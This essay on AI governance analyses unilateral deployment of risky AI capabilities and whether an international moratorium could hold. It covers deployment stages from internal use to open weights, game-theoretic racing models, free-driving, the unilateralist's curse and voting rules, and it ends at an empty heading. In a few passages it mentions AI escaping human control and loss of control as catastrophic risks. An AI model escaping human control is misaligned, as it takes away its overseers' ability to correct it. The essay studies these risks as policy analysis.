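# Unilateral deployment of risky AI capabilities and the prospects for an international moratorium

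## What it means to deploy a risky capability alone

In AI governance, unilateral deployment means that a company or state puts a capability into use without the agreement of others who will bear its effects. The capability may already exist, such as a system that finds and exploits software flaws, or it may be one that companies are still trying to build, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI would match humans at most cognitive work, and ASI would greatly exceed them at nearly all of it. People who fear such systems often propose a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing or deploying a capability, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. But a moratorium restrains only those who comply, and a single actor who goes ahead can still affect everyone.

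Such changes are global side effects, which economists call externalities. They harm or benefit actors everywhere who had no part in the decision. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber, its model for security research, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla began fixing them soon after receiving the reports, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). This benefits everyone who uses Firefox, though nobody consulted them. In a mock power plant, the same model found two unknown flaws in engineering software for protective relays, the devices that cut off faulty equipment on a grid. An attacker with a similar model could seriously harm people who likewise had no say in the decision to build it.

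Proposals for a moratorium differ in what they would stop. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, wants to halt the training of AI models but keep existing ones in use, according to Mediafax's *Dezvoltarea inteligenței artificiale, un risc pentru supraviețuirea omenirii*. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a US bill of June 2026 that has not become law, would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* A statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A pause is any halt, including one by a single company, while a moratorium requires an agreement with at least one other party to stop.

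### From training to open weights

A capability passes through several stages, and an actor can act alone at any of them. During development, engineers train and test a system that does no operational work yet. Internal deployment comes next, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is then doing valuable work. External release gives customers access, usually through an app or a metered connection to the company's own computers, so the company can monitor their use and cut them off. Publishing the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, goes furthest. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

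Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook, and it may matter most. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which will comply with any request, and may let a system change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. As Kwon and Casper point out, unless the company chooses to disclose something, internal use produces none of the user reports and press coverage that follow a public release. Internal use also shapes later systems, because a model that helps with AI research affects how soon its successors arrive and what they can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced systems will go to work first inside the companies developing them, and that competition may lead those companies to cut back external release. If that is right, a moratorium on release alone would not restrict the most consequential deployments.

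Laws differ on whether they cover AI systems that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. Under a proposed US federal act, regulators could enforce only against systems that a company releases externally. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those that exist solely for scientific research. California and New York both explicitly address internal use, but neither state defined how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duties begin. The same act can therefore count as regulated deployment in one place and exempt research in another, which makes it awkward to base an international agreement on "deployment".

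Some recent proposals treat training, internal use and release separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants US law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He would also bar developers from using their latest models to train future ones for 60 to 90 days, which would restrict only internal use, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which grades models by how dangerous they could be, already applies before release. Under it, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development regardless of release plans, and further development should halt until the company has specified adequate ones, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber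 threshold* (2026).

### Who can act alone

A company can act alone only as far as its government lets it. The Trump administration withheld that permission when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, a decision Tallinn praised. Amodei is nonetheless asking Congress to give the government authority to halt development temporarily, which suggests that the existing power has no clear basis in statute. Whether a company has its government's consent makes little difference to people abroad. A hospital in Kenya has no say in the company's decision or in Washington's consent, so from its position the deployment is unilateral either way.

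In a state programme, the government is both developer and regulator, so nobody else in the country can refuse permission. Publishing a model's weights spreads the power to act from a handful of organisations to anyone with enough computing power, which leaves negotiators with no list of parties to invite. The more possible actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them is a free-driver, an actor that finds the activity so attractive that it sets the level for everyone.

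By late 2026 the question was no longer hypothetical, at least for cyber capabilities. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human involvement, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. GPT-6 Astra became the first model at that level on 1 September, after building working exploits for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel in expert-led tests, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected customers can use, and GPT-6.1 Terra, which Help Net Security reports is open to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers with Astra's protections in place. These are all OpenAI's ratings of its own products. Governments,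 meanwhile, disagree about whether to slow down. President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traces his refusal to the rivalry with China, though he has also spoken of "joint guardrails" with Beijing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants human control "at every level" of AI development and a G20 compact to secure it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Several heads of state had already called jointly for control of frontier models in September, and *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. China's position is less clear. The Communist Party's theory journal warned in November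 that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), while Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

### Racing and holding back as a game

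Whether a government would join a halt depends partly on what it expects others to do, and game theory is the usual tool for such problems. A game consists of players, the strategies (here, the choices) open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the result.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a game between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. The gap between *A* and *B* is the first-mover advantage. If both choose the same pace, each has an even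 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to some *x* below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents harms such as new weapons in the wrong hands, loss of control over the AI, or a great-power conflict. This loss is a global side effect, since a country suffers it in full even if only the other accelerated.

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. When both countries hold back, each can expect half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A country that races alone can expect three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 2, which is 8, minus the shared cost. The table gives one country's payoffs for a small shared cost and for a larger one. The rival's payoffs are symmetric.

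| What the two countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country races | 7 | 5 |
| Only the rival races | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |

With the smaller cost, if the rival holds back, racing brings 7 and holding back brings 6. If the rival races, racing brings 5 and holding back brings 3. Racing is better either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the customary names for the four payoffs: temptation (here 7), reward (6), punishment (5) and sucker's payoff (3). Any game with the payoffs in that order is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay's example is a nuclear arms race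 in which building weapons subtracts 1 from a country's payoff and having them alone lets it take 2 from its opponent. The payoffs are then 1, 0, −1 and −2, which are in the same order.

When the shared cost is 3, neither strategy is dominant any more, and each country does best by matching the other. Against a rival who holds back, holding back brings 6 and racing 5. Against a rival who races, racing is still better, 3 to 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both countries race. This second game has two, mutual racing and mutual restraint, and both countries prefer restraint. It has many names, including stag hunt, assurance game and, in the work of Abraham and colleagues, coordination game. "Trust game" describes it best, because the only reason to race is doubt about the other side.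 Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence has this form, on the assumption that states are rational and put their survival first.

In both columns, racing remains the best response to a rival that races, because Abraham and colleagues define the cost so that one racer is enough to trigger all of it. A country that holds back while its rival races therefore avoids none of the danger and only lowers its own chance of coming first. There is reason to doubt this assumption, since a second reckless project could well add to the risk from the first.

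The table also omits a case that may be politically important, in which a government prefers both sides racing to both holding back, perhaps because it expects to win or thinks the dangers are exaggerated. Game theorists call this deadlock. An agreement to hold back offers such a government nothing it wants. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the two countries are evenly matched and that acceleration always has a downside, so mutual restraint always beats mutual racing. Trump's public statements, taken at face value, sound closer to deadlock than to either column of the table.

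### Three answers to a rival's deployment

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears the consequences. It can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or try to coerce the rival into stopping.

Acquiescing to a rival's deployment avoids a fight. Small and medium-sized states may have few other options, and even great powers sometimes acquiesce. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb or, later, the hydrogen bomb. But when other states acquiesce, the rival alone decides how carefully to test the system and what to use it for. If the deployment entrenches the rival's power or values, those states may have no later chance to object.

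An agreement before deployment would have to settle at least what safety standard the system must meet and what it may then do. Nearly every government could accept a safety standard in principle, but someone must still specify how a developer would show that the system meets it. Curing cancer is an easy use to approve, but research in fundamental physics is harder because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. Each side also needs grounds to believe the other will keep its word, which is the problem of credible commitment. The states might build the system together, inspect each other's data centres, or install locks that prevent a large computation from starting until both consent. It is uncertain whether any of these measures would reassure a suspicious rival enough. How much reassurance the states need depends on the game. With the smaller cost in the table, a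 bare promise is worthless because breaking it yields 7 and keeping it yields 6. With the larger cost, a promise that both sides believe is enough.

Coercion ranges from sanctions through covert operations to military attack. A coalition could cut a developer off from chips, cloud computing or the banking system. Its agents could steal the model or sabotage the computers that train it, much as the Stuxnet worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges. It could bomb the site, as Israel did with a suspected nuclear facility in Syria. In the table's terms, a threat lowers the payoff of racing. With the smaller cost, restraint becomes the better reply to restraint if the expected penalty on a lone racer is above 1. Restraint also becomes the better reply to racing if the expected penalty on anyone who races is above 2. These figures exclude the harm to the state that imposes the penalty. Sanctions and sabotage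 have tended to delay determined governments without stopping them. A state that has tried both and failed faces pressure to escalate against an opponent that can retaliate.

Governments can also combine the three, for instance by using a cautious threat to bring a rival back to negotiations. A fourth option is to speed up their own programme and try to deploy first.

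## How one willing actor can decide for everyone

A pause can fail in new ways when a race has more than two players. Some players may leave the restraint to others, which economists call free-riding. One may want much more of the capability than the rest do and impose it on them, which is called free-driving. Or one may honestly misjudge the danger, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The difference matters because better information can correct a mistake but won't stop a player who wants more of the capability.

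### Free-riders and free-drivers

Cutting greenhouse gases is the usual example of a free-riding problem, and *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple model of it. Each of *n* identical countries chooses how much to cut. Each unit of cuts brings the world a benefit *b*, but the country that makes it gets only *b*/*n*. Cutting *q* units costs *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs about *cq*, and a self-interested country stops when *cq* equals *b*/*n*. The world would do best if every country continued until *cq* equalled *b*, so with ten countries, each makes only a tenth of the cuts it should. A company that pauses AI development is in a similar position, since it gives up its own revenue while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the added safety.

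Free-driving produces too much of something instead of too little. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman introduced the term in 2012 for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) cites a cost of around eight billion dollars a year, tiny compared with the cost of cutting emissions. About 35 countries have military budgets of at least $5 billion, according to the book *Geoengineering the gamble*, so dozens of governments could pay for it. A country suffering badly from heat might go ahead even if most of the world objected.

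Weitzman calls geoengineering a "gob", because it can be good or bad depending on who receives it and how much there is. In his model, each country has an ideal level, anyone can add more for free, and nobody can take any away. He thinks counteracting another country's geoengineering would be difficult. The only Nash equilibrium is then the highest level that any country wants, so that country gets its ideal level and all the others get more than they want.

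Suppose, for illustration, that three states want levels of 1, 2 and 6, and that each state's loss is the squared distance between its ideal and the actual level. The third state adds until the level is 6, so the losses are 25, 16 and 0, or 41 in total. The total loss is lowest at the average, 3, where the losses are 4, 1 and 9, or 14 in total. The first two states cannot lower the level by restraining themselves, because they are already adding nothing. Free-driving is therefore awkward for a moratorium, because any number of moderate countries can hold back without changing the outcome. With free-riding, by contrast, each additional country that cuts its emissions helps a little.

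### How honest mistakes add up

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pests. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the story in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to show how a bad decision can come from a group even when nearly everyone in it judges correctly.

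In their model, *N* people can each carry out an act whose true value is *V*, and each wants to do it only if it is good for the world. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's, and each acts if the estimate is positive. The probability that an error is below *x* is *F*(*x*). If the act is harmful, each person rightly holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), and all of them hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. So at least one person acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

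Suppose, for illustration, that the act is worth −1 and that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will mistake the act for beneficial and go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten, even though none of them is selfish or biased. The average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the act happens, tends to be further above the true value. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and pays for it.

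Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an act, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. The outcome then depends on the member whose error is most pessimistic. The table gives illustrative figures for how often an act would go ahead under different rules, with five actors and the same errors as before.

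| Who can decide | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | over 99% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | under 1% | 42% |

This affects how a moratorium should end as well as how it should begin. If any signatory could veto the resumption of development, a system that would benefit the world would be held back more often than not. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets a condition of broad scientific agreement that it is safe, which is somewhere between a majority and unanimity.

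For AI companies, the 58% and 82% are probably too high in one respect. The companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are not independent. If they all made the same error, ten companies would be no more likely to go ahead wrongly than one. The model also assumes that estimates are not too optimistic on average. But people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build don't usually found companies to build it, so the estimates of those able to act are likely to be too optimistic. This selection effect would raise the figures.

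### Why a moratorium needs every capable actor

The economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods, which benefit all countries, by what it takes to supply them. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduces the classification from his book *Why Cooperate?* and applies it to AI. Some goods need only the single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. Others depend on the weakest link. A disease can return everywhere if one country fails to eradicate it. Climate change mitigation depends on the aggregate effort of all countries. Standards, such as those for measuring time, need coordination, and once enough countries use one, the rest have good reason to join. The last type is mutual restraint, where countries supply the good by not doing something. Barrett includes bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research in this type, and a moratorium on AI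 also belongs here.

Mutual restraint does not require agreement on how to share costs. Its weakness is enforcement, which Barrett lists as a challenge for mutual restraint but not normally for single best efforts. AI Impacts classes the technical problem of making superintelligence safe as a single best effort, at least when considered apart from the race, so one willing government could make real progress on it alone, but it could not establish a moratorium without other governments.

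How many actors must join a moratorium for it to work depends on how the harm would come about. If the danger grows with the total amount of AI development, a moratorium resembles a climate agreement. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book in *Book Review*, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much to the climate. A pause could likewise tolerate a few small holdouts. But if a single system could cause the whole catastrophe, for example by escaping human control, then restraint by nine out of ten capable actors does little more than delay it. Even if all parties mean well, the chance that at least one breaks its promise grows with their number. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 90% with two parties, but only about 60% with ten.

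A moratorium only needs the agreement of actors that can build or run a dangerous system. Monaco's signature doesn't matter as long as Monaco can't build or run one. Anything that spreads the capability therefore threatens the moratorium, whatever the recipients intend.

Anomaly also criticizes Barrett for treating international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, when it is far from clear that people around the world want them. Anomaly wants to distinguish what people collectively desire from what is desirable according to some moral theory. This criticism applies with some force to AI, because a government that sees advanced AI as a source of cures, wealth or military strength may not regard a moratorium as a good at all. Such a government is closer to Weitzman's state that wants 6 than to a free-rider tempted to cheat on an arrangement from which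 it benefits.

This affects the choice of remedy. Penalties can work well against free-riders. In Barrett's account, the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly because, once enough countries had joined, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. Anomaly finds this account plausible but incomplete, and adds that cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals the protocol restricted. No such substitute is in sight for a country that wants the most capable AI.

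### Voting on the level

Weitzman proposes addressing the free-driver problem by having an international assembly vote on the level of geoengineering, with votes in proportion to population. Raising the level would take three quarters of the votes, while a quarter would be enough to lower it. An executive arm would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that ignored them.

The three-quarters figure comes from a judgement about how much worse too much geoengineering is than too little. Weitzman supposes that each unit above a person's ideal level does three times as much harm as each unit below it, and gives these harms weights of 3/4 and 1/4. If the level is raised slightly when a share *s* of the population already has as much as it wants, the harm to those people is 3/4 × *s* and the gain to the rest is 1/4 × (1 − *s*). The two are equal when *s* is one quarter. Raising the level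 is therefore worthwhile only as long as at least three quarters of the population want more, which is the question people would vote on. If overshooting were instead four times as bad, the rule would require four fifths.

If the three states that want 1, 2 and 6 have equal populations, they would end up at 1, because only two thirds of the voters would support moving to 2, which is short of the required supermajority. A simple majority would choose 2. Neither rule leads to 3, the compromise with the lowest total squared loss, because votes don't measure how strongly people feel. The total squared loss is 26 at 1, compared with 14 at 3 and 41 when the third state does as it likes.

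Weitzman's result depends on everyone having the same ratio of harms and differing only in their ideal level, and he says he has no strong foundation for this assumption. He also acknowledges that few international votes have been binding. The most serious weakness is that, as he admits, he has no good answer to why a country would join. In the example, the third state gets everything it wants without the assembly and very little with it. Population figures show the same difficulty for AI. The United States, where much of the most advanced development takes place, has about 4% of the world's people, while China and India together have more than a third and could vote down any level.

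He does give one reason for optimism. Countries negotiating over emissions have to settle who will bear the cost before they can agree on a total, but countries negotiating over a free-driver's activity can skip that step because doing less of it has no direct cost. This argument is reasonable for putting particles in the stratosphere but much less convincing for AI, where doing less means giving up revenue and possibly security, and the countries at the frontier would give up the most.

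### Deferring to other people's judgement

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy for honest mistakes that doesn't require the actors to meet. Under their principle of conformity, anyone who acts out of concern for the common good and could carry out or block something alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias that the unilateralist's curse creates.

Actors can reduce the risk that one of them acts on too high an estimate by sharing evidence and talking, but that can be slow, and sharing the evidence is sometimes itself the dangerous act. Each actor can also correct its own estimate of the act's value. Its decision to act only makes a difference if everyone else has decided against acting, and in that case its estimate is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case where the values of possible acts and the errors in estimating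 them both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should then act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four.

The effect is considerable. Without the correction, at least one of four actors carries out an act worth −1 about half the time. With it, the figure falls to 9%. The price is that an act worth +1 now goes ahead 94% of the time instead of almost always. (These percentages are illustrative and follow from the same assumptions.)

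Few people could do this calculation in a real dispute, so Bostrom and colleagues also consider simple norms. An actor might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. But national law is little help when an act has global side effects, since the country that views the act most favourably will be the one that permits it. It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought the technology was a bad idea and so never developed it. A vote among the leading AI developers would have this defect. Letting everyone affected vote would be fairer but much harder to organise.

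Deference can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that humanity might well have been worse off if it had always followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, builds on this concession. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to make doctors wash their hands. The essay argues that society already discourages people from acting alone, through loyalty, lawsuits, lost promotions and much worse, and that another reason to conform would only hold back progress.

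Some of these cases are weak evidence about the curse. As a commenter on the essay observes, everyone in the model is aiming at the common good, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Tubman's opponents were not trying to help the people she freed. Semmelweis is a better counterexample, since most of his colleagues presumably did want their patients to live. But hospitals could try handwashing and stop if it failed. Tolerating mavericks is much easier to defend when their mistakes are small and reversible.

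In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks that society usually has the problem under control. He argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing can catch the dangers. He also thinks it is good that entrepreneurs try, even though they are usually wrong about their prospects. According to Armstrong, the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with rare catastrophes, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He gives future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. Governments have since passed some laws on AI, but the protection is still patchy.

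### How well the models fit AI

Unlike geoengineering, advanced AI is expensive at first, and only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model. This ought to help, because a small group is less likely to contain an extreme optimist and is easier to negotiate with. But most of the expense is in making the first copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies or, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, even ensure that they all receive safety updates. Published models are also sometimes nearly as capable as the leading closed ones. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model at the time on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk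 Management* (2026).

Copying makes the curse much worse by increasing the number of actors who could carry out a harmful act. An act worth −3 is so clearly harmful that a single actor would misjudge it only about once in 740 times. If five organisations could carry it out, the chance that at least one would is below 1%. If a thousand could, the chance is 74%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that every actor has good intentions, but in any group of a thousand, some will have bad intentions.

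The prospect of copying also weakens the case for holding back alone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Withholding them delays only those who cannot get something equivalent elsewhere, and a state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal a model or use a foreign one. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed rather than measured rates, sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, while ordinary defenders need 1.43. After one year, 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders, so withholding would hold back a larger share of defenders. Commey does not conclude that publishing is better, since casual wrongdoers with no other source would gain almost the full capability, and publication is irreversible. But the analysis shows why a developer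 that expects its rivals to publish may see little point in withholding.

A more serious mismatch is that a country in Weitzman's free-driver model cares about the level of geoengineering and not about who provides it. If Bangladesh sprayed enough particles to suit India, India would have no reason to spray any of its own. But a government that wants advanced AI in order to be stronger than its rivals has more reason to deploy when a rival does. One driver is enough to settle the temperature, while AI may have several, each reacting to the others, with no ideal level at which they all stop. A vote on how much AI the world should have would not satisfy them, because each also cares about who has it. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) adds that the reward for overfishing shrinks as the fish disappear, whereas the reward for getting AGI first does not shrink with time.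 It also gives the best reply, which is that the reward may be illusory if racing makes the winner more likely to lose control of what it has built.

The unilateralist's curse rests on an assumption that fits AI badly, that the value of an act doesn't depend on who performs it. Many people who build dangerous technology believe that it does. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on one, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. He still didn't think atomic bombs were good for the world, but he thought a German bomb without a British one would be worse. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. An AI company that fears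 a less careful competitor can reason in the same way. Its mistake would be excessive pessimism about the competitor, which correcting for excessive optimism about the technology would not fix.

Other countries may be able to influence a free-driver without outvoting it. In the model of McEvoy and colleagues, a country wants less geoengineering when there is less warming to offset. Its neighbours can therefore reduce the amount it wants by cutting their own emissions, and if they fear enough harm, they may cut so much that nobody deploys geoengineering, even without a treaty. McEvoy and colleagues call this an anti-driver incentive. It can also lead more countries to join an emissions agreement, though in their examples even the large agreements did not do dramatically better than no agreement. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give a government fewer reasons to want the capability,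 perhaps by sharing the medicines and other products that existing systems help to create. That might satisfy a country that wants the medicines, but it would do little to satisfy one that wants to be ahead of other countries.

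## When a pause serves a state's own interest

Many opponents of an international pause accept that everyone might be safer if all countries stopped developing superintelligence, but they object that each country would still do better by continuing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in a passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to want a treaty will also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, and that either side could break the agreement and win before the other caught up. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, holds that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The essay *The Selfish Moratorium* tries to answer this claim.

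Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build it first: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing for it or soon will be. The view also requires a fifth assumption, that the gain from winning outweighs the added danger of hurrying. Game theory is most useful for assessing the fifth, because it shows how large the danger must be before racing is no longer in a country's interest.

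### When the prize outweighs the danger

The model by Abraham and colleagues pays *A* for reaching AGI first and *B* for coming second. A country that holds back alone has a chance *x* of being first, and any acceleration costs both countries *c*. Against a rival who holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. On average this gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the game a prisoner's dilemma, if

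(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than the left side, the game is a trust game.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If both countries hold back, each can expect 60. With a shared cost of 10, a country that races alone can expect 66, so it races. With a shared cost of 20, it can expect only 56, so it holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If its rival races, it does better by 16 if it races too, whether the shared cost is 10 or 20.

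Only the gap between *A* and *B* matters. If AGI made both countries richer by 1,000, neither would have more reason to race. The benefits people often cite to defend racing, such as medical advances and economic growth, count in this model only to the extent that the winner keeps them to itself. If the loser can buy or copy the technology soon afterwards, *B* is close to *A* and even a small shared cost makes restraint worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues also mention that the second country might do better than the first by learning from its efforts, which would make this a different game.

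The shared cost *c* is an expected value, so a small probability of catastrophe can be enough to push it above 16. Again for illustration, if a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, ten times the value of winning, then *c* exceeds 16 once acceleration raises the probability of catastrophe by more than 1.6 percentage points.

If breaking an agreement all but guarantees victory, as Aschenbrenner argues, *x* is close to zero. The left side is then nearly 40, and a shared cost of 20 no longer deters anyone. He also argues that governments that wake up to AI will notice the prize at the same time as the danger. If *A* − *B* and *c* both double, the comparison comes out the same. Abraham and colleagues treat the reward and the risk as independent, but acknowledge that a link between them could change the countries' choices. A government that becomes more frightened of AI therefore has more reason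 to pause only if its fear grows faster than its estimate of what winning would bring.

Abraham and colleagues assume that acceleration adds to the danger, but someone might instead deny this. Researchers who work on making AI safe need advanced systems to study, and may soon need them as assistants, so faster progress could help them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for safety research for half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it, so researchers reach every level of danger having done less work. They add that several of the dangers are not technical. No advance in machine learning will by itself produce an agreement between the United States and China that stops the loser of a race from starting a war. This reply seems right, but it leaves open how much acceleration adds to the danger, and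 the model's result depends on that number.

The result also depends on the assumption that a single racer causes all of the shared harm. Suppose instead that each country loses 10 if one races and another 20 if both do. A country that raced alone would still do better than if both paused, getting 66 rather than 60. But a country that joined a race its rival had started would gain 16 and lose 20, so it would do better to stay out. Each country would then want to race only if the other didn't, a game known as chicken. A pause would still be unstable, because each country would have a reason to commit to racing early and leave the other to back down.

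### Punishing a cheat before the game ends

Governments revise their AI policies as they watch each other, and repeated interaction is the classic way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If two players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each can cooperate for as long as the other does and threaten to defect forever after a betrayal, a strategy called grim trigger. This fails if they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round, so both defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

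AGI fits neither case neatly, because its arrival ends the game but nobody knows when it will come. Abraham and colleagues therefore give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI.

With the numbers above and a shared loss of 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose for simplicity that the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that cheats gets one round in which it races alone. If AGI arrives in that round, the country gains 16 by cheating. If not, the other country starts racing too, and the odds are even again. Either way, the cheating country eventually suffers the shared loss of 10, which it would have avoided by keeping the agreement. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, cheating therefore brings an average gain of 1.6 and a loss of 10, so the agreement holds.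 Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI in a round is above 62.5%.

So repetition can sustain restraint even when a single round couldn't, but the threat of punishment is weakest just before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant but accept that it may grow as knowledge accumulates. If it does, an agreement that had worked for years could collapse towards the end, without either government changing its mind about the dangers.

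Slow detection does the same damage. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the other country takes ten rounds to notice the cheating, there is a 65% chance that AGI arrives before any punishment begins. Cheating then brings an average gain of about 10.4 (65% of 16), just above the loss of 10.

What countries earn before AGI arrives can encourage either racing or caution. A country that races alone may sell better products, which adds to the temptation to race. But if two racing countries earn less during this period than two cautious ones, perhaps because accidents put customers off, both have a continuing reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is distant enough, this difference outweighs everything else in the model. It's not obvious that cautious countries would earn more, though, and AI companies' present behaviour suggests they expect the opposite.

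### The frontrunner and the laggard

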